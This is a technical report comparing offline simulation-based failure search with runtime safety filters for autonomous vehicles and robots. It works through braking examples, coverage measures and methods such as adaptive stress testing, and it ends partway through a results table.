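# Offline failure search and runtime action filters: which failures of autonomous vehicles and robots each can cover

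## Controllers, failures and the two kinds of check

Autonomous vehicles and robots choose their own movements from sensor data. They move heavy parts near people, so a wrong choice can injure someone. Engineers use two methods to prevent this. Offline search runs the machine's software in a simulator before deployment and looks for situations in which the software causes an accident. A runtime filter runs on the machine itself, checks each action just before the machine carries it out, and replaces actions that look unsafe.

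### The loop and what can go wrong in it

All these machines run a loop in which sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own body, software picks an action from the measurements, and motors or brakes carry it out. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that the loop is closed, because each action changes the world and therefore what the sensors measure next. A car that brakes early faces a different scene a second later than one that brakes late. Recorded footage can't show the scene that the software's own braking would have produced, which is one reason engineers test in simulators.

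The controller is the software that chooses the actions of the vehicle or robot. In tests, it is called the system under test. Its environment includes the road, the weather, other drivers and pedestrians. A disturbance is anything the environment does that the controller does not choose, such as a pedestrian's path, another car's lane change or noise in a sensor reading. Sensor noise counts even though the sensor is part of the car, because the controller does not choose the noise and has to cope with it.

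A safety requirement is a statement, which a program can check, that some bad event does not happen. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the example that the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. They point out that this requirement concerns the car and the pedestrian together, so it cannot be tested on the car's software alone. A run is one course of events from start to end, and a failure is a run that breaks a stated safety requirement.

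In their notation, **x** is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and ψ is the safety requirement. If the controller and the rest of the environment stay fixed, the simulator turns the disturbances into a sequence of states, **s** = f(**x**), and the run is a failure when f(**x**) does not satisfy ψ. Searching for failures therefore means searching through possible disturbance sequences. Because a disturbance can occur at every time step, the number of these sequences grows rapidly with the length of the run.

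This sense of "failure" is narrower than the everyday one. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that has to wash a cup but whose gripper closes without securing it. The missed grasp counts as a failure only if it breaks a written requirement. Likewise, a car that stops on a level crossing passes if the only stated requirement concerns pedestrians. Both methods use the requirement as written, so they miss any problem it leaves out.

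### A car, a pedestrian and 14 metres

A recurring example is a car driving at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, when a pedestrian steps out ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s², so it stops in 2 s. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 m. The car continues at 14 m/s until the brakes engage, so every 0.1 s of delay adds 1.4 m to the distance it needs.

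These simplified numbers are based on constant deceleration and no steering around the pedestrian, but they are still close to ordinary driving. The British Highway Code, as reproduced in Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive*, gives a braking distance of 14 m at 30 mph (48 km/h), plus 9 m travelled while the driver reacts.

If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, a car that brakes at once stops with 6 m to spare. A car that brakes half a second later travels 7 m first. It then has 13 m left but needs 14 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 3.7 m/s (13 km/h).

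### Offline search

In offline search, engineers test the controller in a simulated environment before deployment. A search program picks the disturbances, runs the simulation, measures how close the run came to a failure and uses that measurement to pick the next disturbances. In the braking example, it might vary when the pedestrian steps out, how fast she walks, whether a parked van hides her and how noisy the camera image is. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the program as an adversary that perturbs the environment to make the controller fail. Using each measurement to guide the search matters because engineers often run these tests late in development, when the controller rarely fails. Corso and colleagues note that random sampling can then take impossibly long to find a single failure.

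The simplest version, falsification, looks for any one disturbance that leads to a failure. More demanding versions look for the most likely failure, or estimate how probable a failure is under a model of how often each disturbance occurs in real traffic. All of them usually treat the controller as a black box. The search program supplies inputs and records the resulting actions, without assuming anything about how the controller chooses them. This suits large neural networks, which are generally too big for methods that prove safety mathematically. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the controller is safe. It does raise confidence, and how much it should do so depends on the search's coverage, meaning the share of the controller's failures it would have found.

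The search program can have complete information about what happens inside the simulator. It can read the pedestrian's true position as well as the camera's estimate of it, examine the whole run, rerun it with one detail changed, and use an hour of computing to analyze two seconds of driving. But the simulator represents only those features of the real street that its builders included. A successful search produces a particular sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. Engineers can replay that sequence, find the flaw and repair it in the next version of the controller, but the repair can't protect anyone until that version is on the road.

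The robotaxi company Waymo takes a similar approach. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a simulator that tests the company's driving software in challenging situations and a "Critic" that evaluates the software's performance and identifies what to improve. This is evidence that the industry uses simulation for testing and repair, but weak evidence of how well the testing works, because Waymo is describing its own system.

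### The runtime filter

A runtime filter runs on every pass through the loop while the machine is operating. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, place it between the controller and the machine. The filter takes the controller's proposed action and the current state of the machine and its surroundings, and passes on an action that meets the machine's safety requirements and stays as close to the proposal as it can. Most of the time the two actions are identical. If the controller proposes to hold 14 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, the filter sends a braking command instead.

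*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a filter into three parts: a fallback, which is the action or plan that the machine carries out in place of the controller's own, such as emergency braking; a check of whether the proposed action preserves safety; and a rule that overrides the proposed action when it fails the check. Researchers use many names for the whole assembly, including "run time assurance", "safety filter" and "shield". The controller in this report is what they call the primary or nominal controller.

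A runtime filter has to act before a requirement is broken, while the vehicle can still avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The same is true in the braking example of a car at 14 m/s with the pedestrian 10 m ahead. There, the filter has to act while at least 14 m remain, and somewhat earlier to allow for its own delay.

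The filter has less information and less time than a search program. It works from sensor estimates rather than true positions, can only predict what the pedestrian will do next, and has a fraction of a second to do all this. However, it responds to actual conditions on the street, including combinations of events that nobody simulated, as long as the sensors detect them and its model of the situation holds. It changes the immediate action but doesn't fix the controller, which will propose the same bad action in the same situation again unless somebody reads the log of interventions and corrects the cause.

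Hobbs and colleagues see a main attraction of the filter as its not needing any knowledge of how the controller works. Engineers can swap in a larger neural network without verifying the filter again, because the filter deals only with proposed actions. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that, although a filter should increase confidence in a system, engineers still need some confidence in the controller to begin with.

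Waymo also has a runtime check. According to Waymo (2026), a separate onboard AI-based safety system monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes. "Monitors" is the company's word, and it can mean two different things.

### Alarms and actions

From here on, "runtime monitor" means a component that raises an alarm during operation. It is part of a filter only if the alarm triggers an action.

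Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a case that shows the difference clearly. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The warnings were correct, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system that the air force had begun to fit less than two years earlier recovered the aircraft. It detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

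A conscious human may not do much better. In a review of the academic literature for the road-safety charity Brake, the research body TRL concluded that drivers take 1.5 s on average to perceive an emergency and react to it, while the Highway Code's figures are based on 0.67 s. A car at 14 m/s travels 21 m in 1.5 s. If a monitor in the example car sounded an alarm and left the braking to a driver with average reactions, the car would reach the pedestrian at full speed before the driver touched the pedal.

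Learned monitors for robots have the same limit. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that failure prediction gives warnings but does not itself enforce any physical constraint. One monitor it discusses, SAFE, has a statistical bound on how often it raises an alarm in runs that would have succeeded. The bound does not cover how many failures SAFE catches or whether intervening after an alarm would be safe.

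A designer can close the gap by deciding in advance what each alarm leads to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a required response and a deadline for every monitored condition, because an alarm is useless once no safe intervention remains. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) goes further and designs the monitor and the control software together. The software uses model predictive control (MPC), which replans a short stretch ahead at every step, to move the robot so that a safe fallback always exists, and the alarm triggers that fallback. By the definitions here, this combination is a runtime filter, although the paper's title refers to monitors.

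Terminology varies across the literature. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues acknowledge in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that researchers in their field disagree on what "monitoring" means, and that some use it specifically for checks that interact with the running system.

### Why the car cannot wait for the answer

A runtime filter usually can't hold each proposed action in a queue until a check clears it, because the vehicle or robot may keep moving in the meantime. Many other kinds of software can wait. A bank, for example, can hold a suspicious transfer overnight and release it in the morning.

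A car in traffic has no such queue. It keeps following the last command while the check runs. If that command was to hold speed at 14 m/s, a half-second check has the same physical effect as deciding to drive another 7 m.

The filter also delays good proposals. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at 20 m and the controller correctly proposes full braking at once. Without a filter, the car would stop 6 m short of the pedestrian. If a filter holds the proposal for half a second before approving it, the car hits the pedestrian at 3.7 m/s, as before, so the check causes the failure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that in robots that run on large vision and language models, the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. A check that takes 0.05 s adds only 0.7 m to the stopping distance, so the problem is with slow checks, but more thorough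 checks tend to take longer.

A runtime filter's result can also be out of date. Gao and colleagues note that a machine's body and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a sensible target can be out of date before the machine acts on it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m in half a second, so a filter using a scene that old would check the action against a position 7 m behind the car's actual one.

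A car could be designed to brake whenever the filter has not yet returned a result, but braking is also an action, and a driver behind may not expect it. Stopping safely can also require more than braking. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review, describes fallback manoeuvres that aim for a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop on the shoulder of the road.

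The software's aim then changes from staying within safe limits to reaching one particular safe state, and the car has to steer and brake through traffic to get there. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* expresses this change of aim mathematically.

### An arm beside a person

A robot arm that passes parts to a worker at a bench has the same loop, with the worker's hand in place of the pedestrian. The requirement might be that the arm never touches the hand above a certain force. Industry uses a form of runtime check for this called speed and separation monitoring. Gao and colleagues describe it as keeping a protective distance between arm and person that allows for the motion of both, the arm's reaction and stopping times, and measurement uncertainty. The same factors appear in the braking example, but the scale here is smaller. An arm moving at half a metre per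 second covers 5 cm in 0.1 s.

A stationary robot arm, unlike a stopped car, is not at risk of being hit from behind. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, provides for a monitored stop while a person is present, after which the arm may resume by itself under defined conditions. An arm at rest can often stay there until a slow check finishes, so delaying an action to inspect it is feasible far more often than it is on a road.

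Stopping isn't always safe. Gao and colleagues describe a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over. For an arm holding a heavy part, the risk depends on the kind of stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting the power at once (category 0), braking under control and then cutting the power (category 1), and braking under control with the power left on (category 2). A category 0 stop may drop the part on the worker's hand, even though it sounds like the most cautious of the three.

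## What coverage means for a search and for a filter

Researchers use "coverage" for two different measures. Search coverage is the share of the controller's failures that a search finds. Filter coverage is the share of failures that the filter prevents, out of those the controller would cause alone. Because the two shares measure different things, they can't be meaningfully compared or added.

In an invented example, a controller drives 1 million km through a city without a filter and crashes 100 times. Each crash starts from a hazard, a situation that ends in a crash if the controller acts alone. In 60 of the hazards, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van that the controller should have passed more slowly. In 30, low sun blinds the camera and the controller doesn't brake for a pedestrian in plain view. In the other 10, a car cuts in and the controller brakes too gently.

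Engineers run an offline search on this controller. They also fit a filter that brakes when its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, detects an obstacle too close ahead.

| Kind of hazard | Hazards per million km | Failing runs the search found | Crashes the filter prevents | Crashes left with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind a van | 60 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| Low sun | 30 | 5 | 27 | 3 |
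| Car cutting in | 10 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

### Three measures of a search

The search ran 900 of the 1,000 scenarios the engineers listed, so it covered 90% of the prescribed scenarios. It found two of the three kinds of failure, or 67%. Those two kinds make up only 40 of the 100 hazards, so it covered 40% of the total failure probability. The search missed the most common failure because the list contained no parked vans.

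A search that ignored the list and simulated only pedestrians behind vans would reverse this order, covering 0% of the prescribed scenarios, 33% of the kinds and 60% of the failure probability.

Coverage measured as a share of prescribed scenarios depends on who wrote the list. It also needs interpretation when the scenarios have continuous settings, such as a pedestrian's speed, because no search can run infinitely many values. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a statistical model to predict the results of untested settings from the tested ones. It defines coverage as |P ∪ F| / |Θ|, where Θ is the set of all settings, and P and F are the parts where the method is confident enough to predict a pass or a failure, respectively.

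This measure doesn't require the predictions to be right, so Tu and colleagues add "error recall", |F ∩ F*| / |F*|, the share of the truly failing settings F* that the method predicts to fail. In their tests, a plain grid search had 87.7% coverage but 25.0% error recall. Error recall gives a rare setting the same weight as a common one, so it still isn't a share of failure probability.

Counting kinds of failure instead of failing runs corrects for repetition. The example search reported 50 failing runs, but 45 were variations on a car cutting in. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a real set of failures with only 4 distinct scenarios. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the car's driving. *SimFusion* (2026) therefore uses "failure coverage" to measure how diverse the failures are.

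*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes coverage from "failure rate", the fraction of simulated runs that end in a collision. A search that produces the same collision in every run has a failure rate of 100% but low coverage.

Some simulated failures shouldn't count toward coverage. A simulator may produce a collision by making a car appear from nowhere, or it may not create the conditions the test specified. *WM-Cov* (2026) reports the share of selected results that are valid failures of the driving software, alongside coverage and the number of distinct failure modes. Without this check, a search could raise its coverage with events that can't happen on a street.

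The share of failure probability is the measure most closely tied to injuries because it weights each failure by how often it would occur. But it can hide a rare kind of failure that would be easy to repair. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore treats the crash rate and the discovery of unknown failure modes as separate results of the same test.

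### The failures a search has missed

The example gives the total of 100 hazards. Engineers with a real controller know only what their search found, but every measure except the share of prescribed scenarios needs a total that includes what the search missed.

With a small simulated problem, researchers can estimate the total by brute force. Tu and colleagues sampled 20,000 random settings to estimate the size of the failing region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, ran an automated parking system on a regular grid of settings and used the resulting failures as a reference set. They measured the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure that a search had found, so a smaller value means better coverage.

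In an illustration with two separate failing regions, finding a few failures in both regions scored 0.163. Finding many in one region and none in the other scored worse, at 0.237.

Sorokin and colleagues warn that such a reference set is probably infeasible for larger systems. Their parking scenario had three settings: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. Testing every combination of twenty values for each setting takes 8,000 runs, while ten settings with twenty values each would take about 10 trillion.

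The number of kinds also depends on how engineers group failures. If they split the van hazards into adults and children, the example search has found two kinds out of four, and its coverage drops from 67% to 50% without any change in the search.

Random simulation avoids the grouping problem by estimating the total failure probability directly, but a good controller rarely fails. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports no failures in over 2,000 random runs of a commercial driving system, while two guided searches found some in 300 runs each. Zero failures in 2,000 independent runs puts the failure probability below about 1 in 670 with 95% confidence, which is consistent with a true value of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The guided searches prove that failures exist, but because they steer toward failures, their raw counts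 don't measure how often failures occur in traffic.

Importance sampling can correct for the steering. If a disturbance occurs 100 times as often in the simulation as in traffic, each resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash. This can give an unbiased estimate of the crash rate, but only for the traffic that the simulator represents. A simulator without parked vans would estimate 40 crashes per million km for the example controller instead of 100.

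Even covering a prescribed list of scenarios assumes that the same test gives the same result each time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cautions that this is far from guaranteed with current autopilots. If an autopilot can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, one run isn't enough to call the scenario tested.

### Crashes prevented and false alarms

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) defines a filter's coverage as the number of crashes it prevents divided by the number the controller would cause alone. The example filter prevents 60 of 100 crashes, so its coverage is 60%.

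A filter can fail to prevent a crash because it doesn't detect the hazard or because it detects the hazard but brakes too late. Suppose the lidar detects all 60 pedestrians in the van hazards, but 36 of them appear within the car's braking distance of 14 m. Including the 27 and 9 hazards it handles in the other two kinds, the filter detects 96 of the 100 hazards but prevents only 60 crashes. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) uses "coverage" for the share of failures that a checker flags. By that definition the filter's coverage is 96%, but it would be 60% if coverage meant the share of crashes prevented.

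A filter that never let the car move would have perfect coverage, so evaluating a filter also requires its false alarm rate, FA / (FA + TN). FA is the number of times the filter intervened when the controller's action was safe, and TN is the number of times it left a safe action alone.

A filter with a low false alarm rate can still intervene needlessly many times. Driving a million kilometres at 50 km/h takes 20,000 hours. A filter that checks ten times a second makes about 720 million checks in that time. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, it brakes needlessly about 720 times, or 12 times for every crash it prevents.

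### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage treats every crash alike and leaves out crashes that the filter causes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can include both. They give a safety score S and a mission score M to everything that follows from a situation x, and average over situations according to their likelihood p(x). In slightly simplified notation:

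- safety gain = ∫ p(x) [S_filter(x) − S_alone(x)] dx
- residual hazard = ∫ p(x) [S_perfect(x) − S_filter(x)] dx
- availability cost = ∫ p(x) [M_alone(x) − M_filter(x)] dx

"Alone" means the system without the filter, and "perfect" means a system whose perception makes no errors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without the filter, because S_filter cancels out.

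If each crash in the example scores −1 and the scores are summed over the million kilometres rather than averaged, a perfect system scores 0, the controller alone scores −100 and the controller with the filter scores −40. The safety gain is 60 and the residual hazard is 40. If each false alarm takes away 30 seconds of driving, the availability cost of the 720 false alarms is 6 hours out of 20,000.

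Suppose that five of those needless stops each lead to a rear-end collision. The safety gain falls to 55 and the residual hazard rises to 45. Filter coverage remains 60%, because none of the five collisions would have happened with the controller alone.

The results depend heavily on what is scored as a failure. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who suddenly steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with camera images disturbed by effects such as smoke or sun flare. A runtime check stopped the car when images looked faulty or detections were inconsistent. When they scored undetected perception errors, the safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard 0.060, so the check caught about three quarters of the errors. The availability cost was 0.065.

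For collisions, safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs without the check, and the check prevented only half of them. The availability cost was 0.80. These figures come from only about eight accidents, and the simulated car stopped instantly, which favours the filter.

Scoring monitors on errors is still common. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same framework for a perception monitor and penalizes it for errors it doesn't detect. A good score is evidence about the monitor's alarms, but it doesn't establish how many crashes the car would avoid.

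### The crashes that did not happen

A filter in operation changes the events that engineers would need to observe. When it brakes, nobody can see whether the controller would have braked a moment later. Excluding collisions from behind, the example car's log contains 780 interventions and 40 crashes, but engineers can't use it to distinguish the 60 interventions that prevented a crash from the 720 that didn't. An engineer who counted every intervention as a prevented crash would calculate coverage as 780 / 820, or 95%.

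Simulation can supply the missing comparison. Terrosi and colleagues recorded each simulated trip without the filter until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded actions and let the filter brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms. At its top speed of about 14 m/s, the car travels 28 m in two seconds, twice the braking distance in the example. Repeating the trips with the filter active wouldn't have worked, because an early false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard.

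This gives an exact denominator for those trips but loses some realism. The replay can't show a needless stop causing a rear-end collision, and Terrosi and colleagues left such crashes to later research.

The wider averages in safety gain and related measures are even harder to calculate. Guerin and colleagues explain that nobody can compute every consequence of each situation or state exactly which situations the system will meet. In practice, evaluators approximate the consequences and use a labelled set of test cases, which they have to assume is representative.

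### Why filter coverage does not carry over

The definition of filter coverage leads to a simple formula:

crash rate = hazard rate × (1 − filter coverage)

In the example, the crash rate with the filter is 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 crashes per million km. This calculation holds for one fixed controller in the traffic where engineers measured both factors, provided the filter itself causes no crashes.

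Showing directly that a car crashes very rarely takes an impractical amount of driving. Estimating the hazard rate and the filter's coverage separately takes much less. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory" because a filter's coverage depends on the controller it is paired with. Even if the filter stays the same, one measurement of its coverage may not hold after developers retrain the controller.

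Suppose engineers use the search results to repair all the low-sun and cut-in failures without introducing new ones. The controller now causes 60 hazards, all of them involving pedestrians behind vans. With the old coverage of 60%, the formula predicts 24 crashes. However, the unchanged filter still prevents only 24 of the 60 hazards, so its coverage has fallen to 40% and there are 36 crashes, 50% more than predicted.

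Popov and Strigini explain the drop by showing that coverage is an average of the coverage for each kind of hazard, weighted by that kind's share of all hazards. For the original controller, this is 0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 90% = 60%. After the repair, only the first kind of hazard remains, so coverage falls to 40%. In principle, changing the mix of hazards can move coverage anywhere between 0 and 100%. Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage can't be defined without assuming a particular controller or a distribution of controllers.

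The weights have to be shares of hazards, not traffic. Suppose that in its million kilometres the original car meets 1,000 pedestrians behind vans, 3,000 pedestrians in low sun and 6,000 cars cutting in. Weighting by these counts gives the filter an average coverage of 85%, so the formula predicts 15 crashes instead of 40. The error arises because the controller and the filter perform worst in the same situations. Popov and Strigini express this error as a covariance term, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

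Because of the same overlap, the two kinds of coverage should not be added. The search found 40% of the failure probability and the filter prevents 60% of the crashes, but 36 crashes remain because the filter was already preventing most of the failures that the search found. *EvoEye* (2026) makes a related point: when search is used to improve a runtime monitor, a newly found failure may be of little value if the monitor can already detect it.

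A repair can even make the car less safe. If the same repair also introduced eight new hazards that the filter can't handle, the controller's hazards would fall from 100 to 68, but crashes with the filter would rise from 40 to 44. Terrosi and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in simulation after training a controller further.

Lower coverage does not always mean a worse result either. After the clean repair, the filter's coverage is lower, but the car crashes 36 times instead of 40. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, found the same problem in tests of programs against random memory errors and recommend comparing absolute numbers of failures instead of coverage.

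Reporting coverage separately for each kind of hazard helps, but coverage still depends on the controller. Using the 40% coverage for pedestrians behind vans gives the correct number of crashes after the clean repair, 36. But a retrained controller that passed vans at 16 m/s instead of 14 would need about 18 m to stop, so the filter would prevent fewer of those crashes.

It is reasonable to apply a coverage figure from one setting to another when the mix of hazards stays the same. Popov and Strigini give the example of testing a computer under stronger radiation than it will be exposed to in use. The stronger radiation causes more faults, but if the types of radiation and their spatial distribution are unchanged, there is no reason to expect the checker to catch a different proportion of them. A coverage figure may not carry over after a controller is retrained, because retraining is meant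 to change which mistakes the controller makes.

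## How offline search finds failures

A search program has to compare safe runs by how close they came to a failure. "The car did not hit the pedestrian" is true whether the car missed by 1 cm or by 10 m, so it can't guide the search. Engineers therefore turn the safety requirement into a number that falls as a run gets closer to breaking it.

### From a requirement to a number

Offline search usually scores each run by its robustness, the margin by which the run satisfies the requirement. Robustness is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it broke it.

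Suppose the braking example requires the gap between the car and a pedestrian in its lane to stay above zero at all times. Robustness is then the smallest gap during the run. A car that stops 6 m short of her has a robustness of 6 m. The simulator can let the car pass through her and record where it stops, so a car that stops 1 m past the point of contact has a robustness of −1 m.

For more complicated requirements, engineers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each operator has a rule for calculating robustness. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of the two margins it joins. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a value must always stay below 1.0. If the value is 0.5 at the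 start and 1.2 a second later, the margins are 0.5 and −0.2, so the robustness is −0.2.

Combining several requirements can mislead the search. Margins in different units, such as degrees and metres, are not comparable, and Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the larger numbers can dominate. The search may also keep breaking whichever requirement is easiest to break. Shi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to keep its heading within 90° of the road's direction and its front within 2 m of the centre line. In 50 trials, an established falsification tool broke the heading limit on both sides but never the distance limit. Their own tool, Synthify, works on one requirement at a time, usually the one that has come closest to breaking so far and sometimes one chosen at random.

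### One search, run by run

In the braking example, the search program controls how far ahead of the car the pedestrian steps out (20 to 40 m) and how long camera noise hides her from the controller (0 to 1 s). If the controller detects her at once, the car can always stop, because its braking distance is 14 m and she is at least 20 m ahead.

The controller brakes fully as soon as it detects the pedestrian. If she steps out at distance d and the noise hides her for h seconds, the robustness in metres is d − 14h − 14. The search program receives only this value at the end of each run, not the formula.

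Simulated annealing, one of the standard algorithms, starts from random disturbances and changes them slightly before each new run. It keeps the change if robustness falls. If robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm lowers during the search. Sometimes accepting a worse run lets the search leave a point where every small change raises robustness but a failure lies further away.

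| Run | Steps out at | Hidden for | Robustness | Search program's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 m | 0.2 s | 18.2 m | Starts here |
| 2 | 30 m | 0.3 s | 11.8 m | Keeps the change |
| 3 | 33 m | 0.1 s | 17.6 m | Goes back to run 2 |
| 4 | 24 m | 0.4 s | 4.4 m | Keeps the change |
| 5 | 21 m | 0.6 s | −1.4 m | Reports a failure |

In run 3, robustness rose by 5.8 m. At a temperature of 5, the program had a 31% chance of keeping the change anyway, but in this example it didn't. In run 5, the car traveled 8.4 m before braking and hit the pedestrian at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h).

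Random sampling would do almost as well here. About 11% of the possible settings lead to a collision, so it would take nine runs on average to find one. Guided search has a larger advantage when failures are rarer and there are many more settings. It also needs robustness to fall gradually as the settings get closer to a failure. If robustness stayed at 6 m for every setting that avoided a collision, guided search would be no better than random sampling.

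### The most likely failure

Falsification stops at the first failure, which may be a freak event. An engineer with a week to spend on repairs would rather know about failures that are likely to happen. Corso and colleagues write this as a search for the disturbances **x** with the highest probability p(**x**) among those that break the requirement:

maximize p(**x**), subject to f(**x**) not satisfying ψ

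While a run is safe, the search can minimize robustness. Once it finds a failure, it can switch to minimizing −p(**x**), which moves it from that failure toward more probable ones.

Suppose all the step-out distances in the example are equally likely, and camera noise is less likely the longer it lasts. The search would continue from the failure at 21 m and 0.6 s and end at 20 m and just over 0.43 s, the shortest noise that still causes a collision. With a different noise model, it might end somewhere else. Engineers supply these probabilities to the search, so if their model of pedestrians or sensors is poor, the "most likely" failure may be unlikely in reality.

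A single most likely failure also tells engineers nothing about the next ones. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) instead generate many failures, each about as often as its share of all failures. Their method works backward from collisions to calculate v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure. In a collision v is 1, after a safe ending it is 0, and anywhere else it is the average of v over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each disturbance x is. The simulator then picks disturbances with probability

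π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose that in state s, another car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, which leads to a state with a 50% chance of a collision. Anything else it does leads to a state with a 0.05% chance. The overall chance of a collision from s, v(s), is then about 0.001, and the simulator makes the other car brake hard in about half of the runs that reach s.

The calculation needs a value for every state, which limits its use. In the simulated junction used for testing, each car had 900 possible states, so two cars had 810,000 combinations and five cars had about 590 trillion. For five cars, the researchers therefore solved the problem for the tested car and one other car at a time, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The method found failures more often than the methods they compared it with in both the two-car and five-car tests.

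### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its developers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to driving.

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent here is the search program, rather than the robot as in most robotics work. Its actions are the disturbances, and the car and its controller are part of the world it acts on.

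At each time step, the search program picks an acceleration for every pedestrian and errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator then advances one step and reports whether there was a collision. Because the search program sets everything that would otherwise be random, the same sequence of accelerations and errors always leads to the same state. The program can therefore return to any earlier moment by replaying the sequence up to that point, even if it can't read the simulator's internal state.

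Koren and colleagues use this reward:

- 0 for reaching a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance in metres between car and nearest pedestrian) for reaching the end of the run without one
- −log(1 + M) for every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbances are from their average, roughly in standard deviations. On average, pedestrians in this model keep walking in a straight line and the sensors make no error.

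The large penalty means that any realistic collision scores higher than any miss. The distance term guides the search before it has found a collision, since missing the pedestrian by 1 m scores −11,000 and missing her by 2 m scores −12,000. Once the search can produce collisions, only the last term matters, so the search favours collisions that need less unusual behaviour.

That last term only roughly approximates the log-likelihood of the disturbances. Ten steps with a disturbance of one standard deviation each incur a total penalty of 10 × log 2, or about 6.9. One step with a disturbance of ten standard deviations incurs a penalty of log 11, or about 2.4, which steers the search toward the single large disturbance. Under a normal distribution, which is how Koren and colleagues model pedestrians, that disturbance is more than 10¹⁹ times less likely than the ten small ones. The collision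 with the highest reward is therefore not always the most likely one.

Monte Carlo tree search, one of the two solvers compared, treats the simulator as a black box and builds a tree of possible runs. Each branch is a seed, a number that fixes all the random draws for one time step. The algorithm simulates a run to its end from some point in the tree, records the reward, and tries branches with high rewards more often in later runs.

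Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs an average disturbance. The program samples disturbances around that average. After each batch, it adjusts the network to make disturbances with better-than-expected results more likely.

### Three crosswalk tests

In the experiments, a simulated car approached a crosswalk at 11 m/s (25 mph). Its controller was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. Koren and colleagues modified it to stop for the nearest pedestrian in the road, but it ignored anyone still on the kerb. They say that this controller is not safe and that they wanted to see whether the search would find its weakness.

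In each of the first two scenarios, one pedestrian crossed, starting 2 m from the centre of the car's lane in the first and 4 m in the second. In the third, two pedestrians crossed from opposite sides. In the table, a reward closer to zero means the disturbances in the collision were less unusual.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search (as reported) | Steps, tree search (one average run) | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
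|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
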